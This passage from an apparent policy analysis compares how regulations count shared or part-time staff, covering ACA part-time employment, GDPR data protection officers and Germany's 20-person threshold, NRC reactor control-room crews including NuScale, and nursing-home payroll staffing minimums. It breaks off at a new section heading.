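William Even and David Macpherson (2019) used the same survey to study people who worked part-time but wanted full-time jobs. In *The Affordable Care Act and the Growth of Involuntary Part-Time Employment*, they found more such workers in 2015 than would be expected from the state of the economy, especially in the occupations where the penalty mattered most. They attributed the part-time status of roughly a million people to the Act. Marcus Dillender, Carolyn Heinrich and Susan Houseman compared other states with Hawaii,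 which had required employers to provide insurance since the 1970s. They also found an increase in such workers, by hundreds of thousands, in retail, hotels and restaurants.

The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Cutting a worker from 38 hours to 22 adds to involuntary part-time work but not to the number of jobs just under 30 hours. People also tend to round their hours in surveys, so a cut from 31 to 29 hours is easy to miss. But workers have no reason to protect their employer from a penalty, so an increase in part-time work in these surveys is more likely to reflect a real change in employment than a surplus of firms reporting 49 employees is.

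Household surveys from these years reveal little about the threshold of 50 itself, because the penalty applied to employers with at least 100 FTEs from 2015 but to most of those with 50 to 99 only from 2016. Casey Mulligan studied the threshold more directly by surveying 745 small businesses. He found a cluster just below 50 among businesses that didn't offer insurance, and estimated that the penalty was keeping between 28,000 and 50,000 businesses nationwide under the threshold and had eliminated about 250,000 jobs. Businesses that did offer insurance are a useful comparison because they had little reason to avoid reaching 50. But only a small part of such a sample can be close to the threshold, so the national totals are very uncertain. The businesses also reported their own size, so payroll records would be needed to determine how many jobs were actually lost.

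## Data protection officers: one person, several roles or companies

Some laws require an organisation to appoint someone to oversee its compliance, and lawmakers then have to decide whether that person may do the job part-time or for several companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, allows both under certain conditions. Its data protection officers advise an organisation on the law, monitor whether it complies and deal with the authorities.

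Public authorities must appoint a data protection officer. So must organisations whose core activities involve regularly monitoring people on a large scale or processing sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The GDPR gives no number for "large scale". Breaking the rules on officers can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

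### One officer for many companies

The GDPR's section *Data protection officer* allows a group of companies to appoint a single officer if every establishment can easily reach that person. Poland's data protection authority, UODO, explains in *Can different enterprises not forming part of the same group designate a single DPO?* that a group means a controlling company and the companies it controls. Sharing an officer makes sense for them because they tend to have common internal rules and handle data in similar ways. The officer can also be an outside contractor, who may have many unrelated clients.

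This is full attribution, since each company counts as having an officer no matter how many others share that person. Suppose a full-time officer works 1,700 hours a year for a group of 20 companies. Each company meets the duty to appoint an officer but gets an average of 85 hours a year, or 0.05 FTE.

The limit comes from a separate duty to give the officer the resources to do the job and keep up their expertise. Like the "appropriate" resources in the EU's Code of Practice for AI, these resources aren't quantified. The EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines recommend setting a percentage of working time for officers who aren't full-time, but don't suggest one.

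Dividing an officer's hours by the number of companies can also be misleading. If 20 companies in a group use the same payroll system, the officer might need 60 hours to review it and another five per company to check local settings, or 160 hours in total. A contractor whose 20 unrelated clients each use a different system would need 65 hours for each, or 1,300 in total. Like a base model, the finished review is non-rival, so every company in the group can use it. An average of 85 hours per company may therefore be plenty for the group and far too few for the contractor.

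But a failure in a shared system can affect every company at once. An organisation normally has 72 hours to notify the authority after it learns of a data breach. If a breach of the payroll system affects all 20 companies and each needs four hours of the officer's advice, that is 80 hours of work in three days. A group that plans for its officer's average workload over the year would need a deputy for such days.

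### When a second job disqualifies

An officer may have other tasks, provided that the organisation ensures they don't create a conflict of interests. The leading case on what counts as a conflict began at X-FAB, a chip manufacturer in Dresden. An employee, whom the courts call FC, chaired its works council, the body that represents employees, and was vice-chair of the central works council for three companies in the group. SCL's *CJEU rules on dismissal of a data protection officer under the GDPR* (2023) reports that each company separately appointed him as its officer from June 2015.

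Thuringia's data protection authority later asked the companies to dismiss him from the post, which they did with immediate effect, according to Reed Smith's *CJEU rules on DPO conflicts of interest under the GDPR*. FC sued to keep the post, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to tell whether two roles conflict.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the CJEU held that a conflict of interest may exist if the officer's other tasks involve determining the objectives and methods of processing personal data. Such an officer would have to review their own decisions. The national court decides whether a conflict exists in a particular case. Hunton's *CJEU Clarifies Rules on Conflict of Interest in Relation to DPO Role* notes that the court must consider all relevant circumstances, especially the organisation's structure.

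The judges also let EU countries protect officers against dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does. Germany, for example, requires a good reason for dismissal. But that protection can't force a company to keep an officer who isn't independent.

The Federal Labour Court ruled against FC in June 2023. It found that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with being the data protection officer, because the council decides which employee data to request from the employer and how to use it. The ruling did not depend on how many companies FC served, and working fewer hours for the works council would not have removed the conflict.

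The test could disqualify many managers. Matheson's *Two Hats, Many Clashes* gives the example of a data protection officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer, which the law firm describes as common in Irish and multinational businesses. But a training manager who has no say over how the company uses data could normally also be the data protection officer.

The test is less clear for an officer who has a financial interest but no power to decide how data is processed. For example, an officer might spend half the week selling a product that relies on customer data, and earn a commission. The officer doesn't decide how the company processes the data, but would lose money by recommending that it stop. A national court could still find a conflict, because the CJEU didn't say that conflicts arise only when an officer makes those decisions.

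In September 2022, the Berlin data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against a subsidiary of an e-commerce group over such a conflict. The subsidiary's data protection officer was also managing director of two service companies in the same group, which processed personal data on the subsidiary's behalf. The officer was therefore supposed to monitor companies he or she ran. The authority had issued a warning in 2021, but a later inspection found that nothing had changed. The fine wasn't yet final when the authority announced it.

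The group could legally share one data protection officer among the three companies, but this officer also managed two of them, which broke the law.

### Hours and independence

A data protection officer shared by several companies may not have enough time for each, and one who also holds another role may not be independent. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) can help with the first problem but not the second, as three hypothetical cases show.

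| Officer | FTE for data protection | Decides how to process data? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, shared by 20 companies | 1, or 0.05 per company | No | Time |
| Head of IT at one company, four days a week as officer | 0.8 | Yes | Independence |
| Training manager at one company, one day a week as officer | 0.2 | No | Time, if the company is large |

If a rule required each company to have at least 0.5 FTE of an officer's time, the head of IT would qualify and the training manager would not. But the head of IT shouldn't hold the post at all, and one day a week may be enough for a small company.

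Too little time and a conflict of interest also need different remedies. Hiring a second full-time officer would raise the time per company in the group from 85 to 170 hours. But a head of IT who spent more time as data protection officer would still be making decisions that the officer has to check. Someone else would have to take over either those decisions or the officer's post. A rule that combined both requirements would therefore check for conflicts first and count a conflicted officer's hours as zero.

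A part-time data protection officer can lack both time and independence. The GDPR forbids employers from instructing the officer on data protection work or punishing the officer for doing it, but it doesn't stop a manager from filling the rest of the officer's week with other work. An officer who has to ask that manager for every extra hour depends on someone who might prefer less scrutiny.

### What officers told the authorities

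In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether officers had the position and resources that the law requires. They contacted officers and organisations in the public and private sectors and analysed more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, summarised the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

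Most of the officers said they had the necessary skills, clearly defined tasks and regular training, and weren't told how to do their job. Most also thought they had the means to do it. In most cases their organisations consulted them and generally followed their advice. The board called these results encouraging, but found that too many officers lacked resources, expertise or independence, or didn't report to the highest level of management. Some organisations had no officer even though the law required one. The board recommended giving officers enough time and resources to keep their knowledge up to date, and called on authorities to do more to raise awareness and enforce the rules.

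These are mostly self-reports, which are more reliable about time than about conflicts of interest. An officer usually knows when the work doesn't fit into the week. But a head of IT who also serves as data protection officer and thinks the two roles go well together will probably report no conflict, so an authority would have to look at what the other job involves. Organisations have an even stronger reason to give a favourable answer, because they are the ones that could be fined.

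The size of the sample doesn't fix this, and the countries didn't contribute equally to it. The 17,000 replies from 25 authorities average about 680 per authority. But the Irish authority, which covers the European headquarters of many large technology companies, sent questionnaires to only 100 organisations, according to *EDPB Adopts Report on the Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (Miller, 2024). It treated them as a fact-finding exercise.

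### Germany's 20-person trigger

The GDPR's conditions for appointing an officer depend on what an organisation does with data, and Germany adds a condition based on staff numbers. A private organisation there must appoint an officer if, as a rule, it has at least 20 people constantly engaged in automated processing of personal data. Below that number, it may still need one under the GDPR, or under German law if its processing is risky enough to require a formal impact assessment.

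The threshold was ten people until 2019. When the governing parties proposed the increase, Deutsche Handwerks Zeitung's *Datenschutzbeauftragter künftig erst ab zwanzig Mitarbeitern nötig* explained who counts as constantly engaged. Someone who permanently manages customer or staff records counts, but a tradesperson who only handles customers' names and addresses doesn't.

The German statute counts persons, and the usual reading is that a part-time worker counts as one. Suppose a heating company has 50 employees:

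| Group | People | Counted by headcount | Counted by FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time office staff | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Half-time office staff | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Fitters who only see names and addresses | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 22 | 17 |

The company needs an officer because the law uses headcount. If the company replaced six of its half-time office workers with three full-time ones, it would have 19 people processing data and fall below the threshold, although the hours of data work would stay the same. Headcount therefore favours companies that give the work to fewer people. That may reduce the risk of a leak a little, but probably not enough to make the officer unnecessary.

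The duty applies to each company that processes data, so headcounts are not added together across a group. Two subsidiaries with 15 people each would both be below the threshold, even though the group has 30. The words "as a rule" prevent a brief seasonal peak from triggering the duty.

Germany may soon abolish this threshold. On 4 December 2025 the federal and state governments agreed to repeal it and rely only on the GDPR's conditions, according to *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) by the BvD, the professional association of data protection officers. In July 2026 the governing parties agreed on a milder "reduction" in the number of officers at small and medium-sized firms. Haufe's *Datenschutzreform der Koalition* reports planned exceptions for sensitive areas such as health data and systematic profiling. But in the autumn David Diehl, an interior ministry official,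 again described the plan as removing the duty to appoint an officer, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *BvD: Datenschutz risikobasiert und nicht nach Unternehmensgröße reformieren*.

The threshold still appears to be in force. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026), a bill from the chamber that represents the states, would reorganise the authorities' work but leave the threshold unchanged. The federal cabinet adopted its own outline for a central supervisory authority in December 2026, but dpa-AFX's *Datenschutz für Unternehmen* (2026) reports that there was no bill yet. In *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*, netzpolitik.org expects the wider reform of the data protection act in 2027.

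If Germany repeals the threshold, the heating company will probably no longer need an officer, because monitoring people is not its core business. A company with eight employees that analyses the DNA of 100,000 customers will still need one. Diehl argued that firms should decide for themselves how to organise data protection, and that the GDPR would continue to apply. The heating company could also keep its officer. Thomas Helbing's *Designation of the Data Protection Officer* notes that any organisation may appoint one voluntarily.

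The BvD replies that the company's other duties would stay the same and its managers would have to pay lawyers for advice instead. The association represents the people whose posts are at stake, but Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, makes a similar argument. He warns in netzpolitik.org's *Schwarz-Rot will 99 Prozent der deutschen Unternehmen vom Datenschutz ausnehmen* that firms would lose expertise and authorities would lose a contact inside the firm.

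Counting office workers is a poor way to find risky uses of data, so repealing the threshold would mostly remove officers from firms whose processing isn't especially risky by the GDPR's criteria. But a firm can easily check whether it has 20 people processing data, whereas the GDPR's term "large scale" is open to argument, and a firm without an officer may have nobody to ask whether it applies. Michael Will, who heads Bavaria's authority for private companies, has suggested letting authorities order a firm to appoint an officer, for example after a violation. That would target the duty better than a headcount, but authorities would first have to find the violations, and netzpolitik.org reports that rising numbers of complaints already leave them little time for inspections of their own.

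## Nuclear control rooms: shared operators and combined posts

A power failure or an earthquake can affect two nuclear reactors at once, so an operator who serves both may not be able to deal with them one after another, the way a data protection officer who serves 20 companies usually can. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore requires a minimum number of licensed operators on every shift, and the number depends partly on how many reactors share a control room.

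### The shift table

The numbers are in a table in section 50.54(m) of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1983. It counts two kinds of people on site: operators, who run the controls, and senior operators, who are also licensed to direct them. When every reactor (or "unit") at a site is running, the minimum per shift is:

| Site | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, one control room | 2 | 2 | 4 |
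| Two units, one control room | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Two units, two control rooms | 3 | 4 | 7 |

Two single-unit plants on separate sites need eight people in total. Building both units on one site saves one person, and running them from one control room saves another two, a senior operator and an operator. Covering one post around the clock takes about 4.2 FTEs, so the shared room saves about 8.4 FTEs before allowing for holidays and illness. The shared room saves staff only while both units are running. If one is in cold shutdown, the minimum is two senior operators and three operators, whether the units share a control room or have separate ones.

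Criteria that the NRC issued in 1980 explain the number of senior operators. One has to be in the control room at all times, and the shift supervisor has to be free to move around the site, so even a single unit needs two. Two control rooms need one each, plus the supervisor. The number of operators follows a similar pattern, with one for each unit and one more for each room. For U units and R control rooms:

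senior operators = R + 1

operators = U + R

The regulation doesn't state these formulas, but they reproduce all three rows of the table and fit a footnote to it. *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), interprets the footnote as suggesting two senior operators and four operators for three units in one room.

The table therefore counts staff in two ways. Each unit has one operator it doesn't share, while everyone else in the room counts in full for every unit there. A senior operator who supervises the movement of nuclear fuel may have no other duties while doing so.

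### The advisor who may also command

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after its operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency cooling water. The NRC staff paper *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021) describes one remedy. From 1 January 1980, every nuclear plant had to have a shift technical advisor on duty. The advisor needed a degree in engineering or science (or the equivalent) and training in how the plant behaves in an accident. The advisor helped the shift supervisor work out what was happening and what to do, but could take no part in "manipulation of controls or command of operations". One advisor could serve several units at the same site.

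The NRC meant the post to be temporary, until operators had better training and control rooms had better displays. Its staff then proposed a rule requiring at least one senior operator with a degree on every shift by 1987, according to ACRS (1983). In October 1985, the Commission instead let plants either keep a separate advisor or have one of the senior operators already required by the shift table fill both posts. It preferred the combined post, ideally held by the supervisor, now called the shift manager.

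A combined post counts one person in full toward two requirements. A single-unit plant needs five people per shift with a separate advisor and four with a combined post. The person in the combined post must have a senior operator's licence, the advisor's accident training, and either a professional engineer's licence or a degree in engineering, engineering technology or a physical science.

In 1989 the Commission argued that plants are safer if the licensed people on each shift combine academic knowledge with a lot of practical experience. A separate advisor doesn't need an operator's licence, so the crew may get advice from someone who has never run the plant. Someone in the combined post understands the physics, knows the controls and has the authority to act. A separate advisor also has little emergency work on a normal shift, although many plants fill the time with technical reviews.

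The objection to combining the posts is that an accident creates work for both at once. Suppose that in the first hour the shift manager needs 50 minutes to direct the crew, declare an emergency and call for help, and the advisor needs 40 minutes to check the readings and question the diagnosis. One person holding both posts would have 90 minutes of work to do in 60. Averaged over a year, the advisor's emergency work would be close to zero, so combining the posts would look harmless. Someone who has misread the instruments and is busy acting on that reading is also unlikely to notice the error, even though a shift manager, unlike a head of IT who doubles as data protection officer, has no interest in hiding a mistake.

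The 1985 conditions don't address this, because they concern what the person knows, not how much one person can do at once. The Commission's view also seems inconsistent. In 1989 it praised the advisor for providing an "independent" assessment, four years after encouraging plants to give the job to the person in command. In a 1984 letter to the NRC, the advisory committee noted that the assistant shift supervisor could hold the combined post instead. That would at least leave the supervisor with a second person to consult. The committee endorsed the policy, but some members added differing views.

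In 2021 every operating US power reactor still had an advisor on shift, either in a separate post or a combined one.

### Twelve reactors and three operators

NuScale Power, a US company, designs small reactors called modules and planned to run up to 12 of them from one control room. The shift table doesn't cover such a plant, but extending its pattern would give a crew of 15. A separate paragraph of the regulation requires someone at the controls of each fuelled unit, which alone would take 12 people. NuScale proposed a crew of six in 2015 and later reduced it to three.

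| Basis | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of the shift table | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| NuScale's first plan, including an advisor | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| NuScale's second plan, without a separate advisor | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Whether three people are enough depends mostly on how quickly they have to act. Suppose each of 12 modules needs 15 minutes of an operator's attention during a 12-hour shift. That is 180 minutes in total, or a quarter of one operator's time, so one operator would be more than enough if the work were spread evenly over the shift. But if all 12 modules need their 15 minutes at the same moment, finishing the work within 30 minutes takes six operators (180 ÷ 30), while finishing it within 90 minutes takes two.

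In all the accidents that a NuScale plant must be designed to withstand, automatic systems put each module into a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours without operator action. In the much rarer accidents in which several safety systems fail, only two operator actions are considered important, and one person can perform either from the control room. In the most urgent case that NuScale analysed, the operators had about 90 minutes to add water.

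The company also tested its crews in a simulator of the 12-module control room. Its report and the NRC's evaluation of it both appear in NuScale Power (2021). In August 2016, two crews of six each worked through three scenarios. In May 2019, two crews of three worked through three new ones:

- The reactor core of one module was damaged whatever the crew did, which was meant to put the operators under stress.
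- One module had a severe accident while another had problems of its own.
- One event affected all the modules at once, and the crew had to shut them down by hand.

NuScale made the scenarios harder by adding failures of the automatic systems. The NRC wanted to know whether the crew could manage the most demanding tasks under realistic conditions, including doing several things at once. Both crews met every deadline. The only unfinished task was an administrative one without a deadline, which the operators put aside to deal with a fault.

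The operators also rated their workload on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages for the three positions were between 13 and 21, but performance at peak workload is more informative than these averages. The highest workload came in the scenario that nobody could win, when one supervisor's score reached 80, and the crews still met their deadlines. In questionnaires during the scenarios, the operators answered an average of 97 percent of questions about the state of the plant correctly.

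A company could make its own staffing trial too easy, so the details of NuScale's 2019 trial matter. NuScale wrote new scenarios because it had already published the old ones, and chose the first set of demanding tasks at random. It said it picked participants by availability and location, regardless of how they had done in earlier tests. Only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up in their training. NRC staff watched recordings of all the runs.

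Six successful runs are weak statistical evidence. A crew with a 39 percent chance of failing each run would still pass all six about 5 percent of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The NRC's decision is easier to defend because it also relied on the design, which gives operators few chances to make mistakes under time pressure.

The trial may not have tested the worst case either. All three operators were in the control room when each scenario began, although the staffing plan lets one of them be anywhere on site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that the remaining two would have ample time and that less urgent work could wait until the third returned. The NRC accepted this answer, but a trial that began with two operators would have been simple to run and would have tested the claim directly.

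### Who does the advisor's work?

NuScale reviewed the advisor's duties one by one and, after removing duplicates and outdated items and splitting some others, had a list of 27 tasks. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already had. Eight concerned the emergency plan, for which the crew could get help from the plant's emergency organisation, and two were administrative notifications that could wait. New displays also do part of the advisor's work by continuously monitoring the most important safety functions and directing operators to the right procedure.

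This is better evidence than an average workload, because it shows which tasks could overlap and who would have to do them. But the plan gives both senior operators several roles. One serves as shift manager, control room supervisor and the first person in charge of the emergency plan. The other works as a reactor operator, gives independent advice and takes over in the control room when the supervisor leaves. If an accident begins while the supervisor is elsewhere on site, the second senior operator must take charge and the only other person in the room is at the controls, so nobody is left to give independent advice until the supervisor returns.

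The NRC accepted the plan in May 2021, provided that the plant keeps the features that justify it. Analyses of the accidents the plant is designed to withstand may not rely on operator actions. No more than two other operator actions may be important, and a single operator must be able to carry them out from the control room. The plant must also keep the displays and train its operators in the relevant engineering and in limiting core damage. A plant that changes NuScale's assumptions about operators' other duties must check the effect on workload. Those assumptions include that the three operators don't serve on the fire brigade and that a fourth person, without an operator's licence, handles calls to outside agencies in an emergency. Each plant would still need its own exemption from the ordinary staffing rules.

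The advisory committee agreed that three operators were enough but warned that the decision could become "a strong precedent". It recommended adding independent engineering expertise at the first plant from startup until its operators have experience with several modules. It also wanted operators to practise with displays that fail partially and confusingly, because operators might come to trust the computers too much. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, committee member Dennis Bley called his support "narrow agreement" that applied only to the systems and practices planned for NuScale.

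### Part 53 has no shift table

Part 53, a newer set of licensing rules for nuclear plants, extends this approach to other designs. According to NRC guidance, it lets the applicant propose how many licensed operators the plant needs, in which positions and with what qualifications, instead of prescribing a number for each unit. The proposal has to suit the plant's design and the operators' workload. Once the NRC approves the staffing plan, the plant has to maintain that staffing until it has closed permanently and removed its fuel, according to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

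Some requirements apply whatever number the applicant proposes. Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work. Plants that depend on human action to control an accident must have senior operators as supervisors.

Part 53 also replaces the fixed advisor post with a duty to make engineering expertise available. Under NRC guidance on staffing plans, the applicant must describe how operators will get help, in any plant condition, with situations that their training and procedures don't cover. The expert doesn't have to be a dedicated advisor on the shift, so sites could share one.

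Suppose ten plants share one on-call engineer, and each needs an hour of telephone advice a month. One engineer can easily handle ten hours a month. But if a regional blackout affects all ten plants and each needs an hour of advice within the first two hours, they need five engineers. Ten separate simulator trials, each with the engineer free to answer, wouldn't reveal the shortage. The NRC would have to test the plants together, or require each applicant to show who answers the telephone when the engineer is already helping another plant.

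## Nursing homes: administrative nurses and staffing minimums

Nursing home residents need help with washing, eating and medicines every day, so regulators measure a home's staffing in hours per resident day, which is the total hours nursing staff work in a day divided by the number of residents that day. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) tracked about 15,650 US homes in 2017 and 2018 and found an average of 3.85 hours. Spread over 24 hours, that is one staff member for about six residents.

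Three groups do most of the nursing in nursing homes. Registered nurses usually train for two to six years, licensed practical nurses for about one year, and nurse aides for a few months. A simple total of staff hours counts an hour from any of them the same.

### Five nurses with two jobs

Suppose a home has 100 residents and its staff provide 300 hours of care a day. The home also has five nurses who each work eight hours a day and spend half that time on administration, such as staff schedules and records.

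| What counts for the five nurses | Total hours | Hours per resident day | Meets a minimum of 3.3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole shifts | 340 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Only the care half | 320 | 3.2 | No |
| Nothing | 300 | 3.0 | No |

A minimum of 3.3 hours per resident requires 330 hours a day. The home has ten hours to spare if whole shifts count, but is ten hours short if only the half spent on care counts. Ten hours a day is 3,650 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs, so the counting rule is worth a lot of money to the home.

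The argument for counting whole shifts is that some administrative work, such as planning a resident's care, benefits residents, and a nurse at a desk can still help when somebody falls. But if desk work always counted, a home could meet the minimum by adding hours of paperwork.

### The 2024 federal minimum and its repeal

In May 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, published a staffing minimum for the nursing homes it pays. It required 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, with at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. The other 0.48 could come from any nursing staff. A registered nurse also had to be on site 24 hours a day. This was the stricter requirement for homes with 43 residents or fewer, where 0.55 hours per resident adds up to less than 24 hours a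 day.

CMS planned to phase the rule in over three years, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025). Republican-led states and two industry groups, LeadingAge and the American Health Care Association, sued, as Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) reports. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) describes what happened next:

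- In 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down the hourly minimums and the round-the-clock nurse, because the government had exceeded its legal authority.
- On 18 June 2025, a federal court in Iowa also ruled against them.
- On 4 July 2025, a new law barred CMS from enforcing them until 30 September 2034.
- On 3 December 2025, CMS published the repeal, which took effect on 2 February 2026.

CMS had never enforced the minimums. It now argued that a uniform standard did not reflect differences in local labour supply and in how ill residents are, and that rural and tribal homes might have to close. It estimated that the repeal would save nursing homes about $5.5 billion a year and raise Medicare spending by roughly $0.3 billion.

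The federal rules now require "sufficient" nursing staff, without setting a number of hours per resident. Unless it has a waiver, a home needs a licensed nurse on duty around the clock, a registered nurse for at least eight consecutive hours every day, and a registered nurse as full-time director of nursing. For the home with 100 residents, eight hours a day is 0.08 hours per resident, about a seventh of what the 2024 rule required from registered nurses. The American Hospital Association's *CMS repeals minimum staffing requirements* (2025) notes that homes must still assess what care their residents need after the repeal.

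The rules allow a home's director of nursing to also serve as charge nurse, the nurse who runs a shift, only if the home averages 60 or fewer residents. This is presumably because the director of nursing in a larger home has little time to run a shift as well.

Many states also have their own staffing rules, which vary from one state to another, as CMS notes.

### Who counts in the payroll data

Nursing homes used to report their own staffing for a short period around their annual inspection, and officials rarely audited the figures. The Affordable Care Act required them to report from payroll records instead. CMS has collected these reports since 2016 in a system called the Payroll-Based Journal and has used them in its public five-star ratings since April 2018, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019).

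Each quarter, homes submit each person's paid hours for each day. CMS's *Electronic Staffing Data Submission Payroll-Based Journal Long-Term Care Facility Policy Manual* (2025) explains how to report staff with several roles or workplaces.

| Person | What the home reports |
|---|---|
| Nurse who does some paperwork during a care shift | The whole shift as a nurse |
| Nurse whose main job is administration | The whole shift as a nurse with administrative duties |
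| Nurse who manages a unit for four hours, then works on the floor for four | Four hours in each category |
| Director of nursing | All hours in a separate category |
| Contract or agency nurse | Paid hours on site, marked as contract work |
| Nurse shared with a hospital or assisted living community | Only hours for the nursing home's residents |
| Nurse from the company's head office | Care given on site, but not monitoring or inspection preparation |
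| Aide who also cooks and cleans | Only the care hours as an aide |

CMS requires a home to divide the hours of an aide who also cooks between the two jobs, but a nurse's whole shift is normally counted under her primary role. None of the five nurses in the example has an obvious primary role, because each spends exactly half the shift on administration. Unless they switch completely from one job to the other partway through the shift, the home has some freedom to choose which job title to count their hours under.

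How much a nurse's job title matters depends on which categories a regulator counts. The star ratings include both directors of nursing and nurses with administrative duties, according to AAPC's *PBJ Is Here*, so either title would give the home 3.4. Illinois's staffing ratio counts half of a director's hours, according to guidance published by LeadingAge Illinois, and seems to exclude other registered nurses with administrative duties. One home asked whether it could report its assistant director as a director and was told no. The change would have added four hours to its count for every eight-hour shift.

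Meal breaks can affect compliance as much as administrative hours do. Homes must subtract at least 30 minutes from every full shift, even if the employee works through the break or gets paid for it. If all 340 hours in the example came from eight-hour shifts with a paid break, the reportable total would be 318.75 hours, or 3.19 per resident. The home would fall below the 3.3 minimum even with its administrative nurses counted in full.

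Staff who work in two homes are harder to check. Each home assigns its own identification numbers to workers, and these are not allowed to contain personal information such as a social security number. If two homes claimed the same nurse for the same eight hours, the national data alone would probably not reveal it, and an auditor would have to compare the two payrolls.

### Self-reports, payrolls and audits

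When the first payroll figures became public in 2018, journalists compared them with the earlier self-reports. Seven in ten of the more than 14,000 homes had lower staffing in the payroll figures, and the average decrease was 12 percent, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Data can help reporters investigate staffing levels in area nursing homes*. KFF Health News' *'Like A Ghost Town'* reports that an average home had nearly twice as many residents per worker on its worst-staffed days as on its best-staffed days.

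Fangli Geng, David Stevenson and David Grabowski (2019) made a similar comparison for more than 15,000 homes, using payroll data from April 2017 to March 2018. Kacik (2019) reports in *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations* that the self-reported figure was higher than the payroll figure 70 percent of the time, and that for-profit homes were more likely to report higher numbers. These homes were not necessarily lying, because staffing rose in the week before an inspection, peaked during the inspection week and then fell, as Physician's Weekly reports. A home could therefore report its staffing for those days accurately, even though the figure was too high for the rest of the year.

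Staffing was also lower at weekends, when registered nurses spent 42 percent less time with residents than on weekdays, licensed practical nurses 17 percent less and aides 9 percent less. Williams and colleagues found a drop of about 17 percent for all nursing staff together. Suppose a home with 100 residents provides 350 hours of care each weekday and 17 percent less, or 290 hours, on each weekend day. Its weekly average is 3.33 hours per resident per day, which meets a minimum of 3.3. If the minimum applied to each day, the home would fail it on Saturdays and Sundays, when it provides only 2.9 hours per resident.

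Payroll data can be wrong too. *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), checked the hours reported for registered nurses in March 2024. In 45 of 100 sampled items, the records didn't support the reported hours. The auditors estimated that about 938,000 hours nationwide, or 5 percent, lacked support. These hours involved 42 percent of the nurses and averaged about 18 per affected nurse for the month.

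Nurses may still have worked the unsupported hours, and 5 percent is less than the gap journalists found between payrolls and self-reports. But if 5 percent of all the hours in the example were unsupported, a reported 3.4 would fall to 3.23, below the minimum.

### Extra staff for the inspectors

Daily payroll data also let economists measure how homes behave when inspectors visit. In the working paper *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) studied over 15,000 homes from 2017 to 2019. They compared the days around an inspection with more distant days at the same home, controlling for year, month and day of the week.

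On the day before an inspection ended, nurses worked 8.0 percent more hours than usual and aides 3.4 percent more. Total staff hours rose 5.9 percent, or 23.6 hours per home. The increase disappeared the day after the inspection. The additional nursing hours came almost entirely from the homes' own employees, who apparently worked extra shifts.

Some of the extra staff may have helped the inspectors, as Grabowski pointed out about the earlier study. That explanation doesn't fit Chen and Dillender's other finding that, at the peak, admissions fell by 9 percent and temporary discharges, mostly to hospitals, rose by 4 percent. Fewer residents mean more hours per resident, even if nobody works longer. In the example, a home that provides 320 hours would reach 3.33 hours per resident if four of its 100 residents were away. The changes in the study were much smaller, since an average home admits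 less than one person a day.

Inspection ratings were still informative. Chen and Dillender estimated that staying in a home with an above-median rating lowered the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points. If most homes look better than usual during an inspection, their ranking can stay the same. Compliance with a minimum is more easily distorted, because a home that normally provides 3.2 hours needs an increase of only about 3 percent to pass at 3.3.

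Homes also adjust over longer periods. Inspections are unannounced, but about three quarters take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) measures homes' effort with an index that combines staffing with measures of care, such as the use of antipsychotic drugs. Effort and patient survival were both lowest in the middle of the inspection cycle and rose as the next inspection became likely.

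In a model based on these data, making inspection dates unpredictable has the same estimated effect on homes' effort as conducting 12 percent more inspections. The regulator would have slightly less up-to-date information about homes, because some would go longer without a visit. That drawback seems small, although the estimate depends on homes responding to random dates as the model predicts.

CMS could also use the payroll data to check every day of the year, but homes may respond to a penalty based on the data by doing only enough to avoid it. In 2018 CMS began giving homes one star for staffing if they had at least seven days in a quarter with no registered nurse. A day with one hour of registered-nurse time didn't count toward the penalty. Afterwards, according to HHS OIG, 27 percent fewer homes reported days with no registered nurse, while 7 percent more reported days with some registered-nurse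 time but less than the required eight hours. HHS OIG considered this an overall improvement, which is reasonable, since a short visit from a nurse is better than none. At the time, however, CMS didn't use the payroll data to enforce the eight-hour requirement.

### Cheaper staff who count equally

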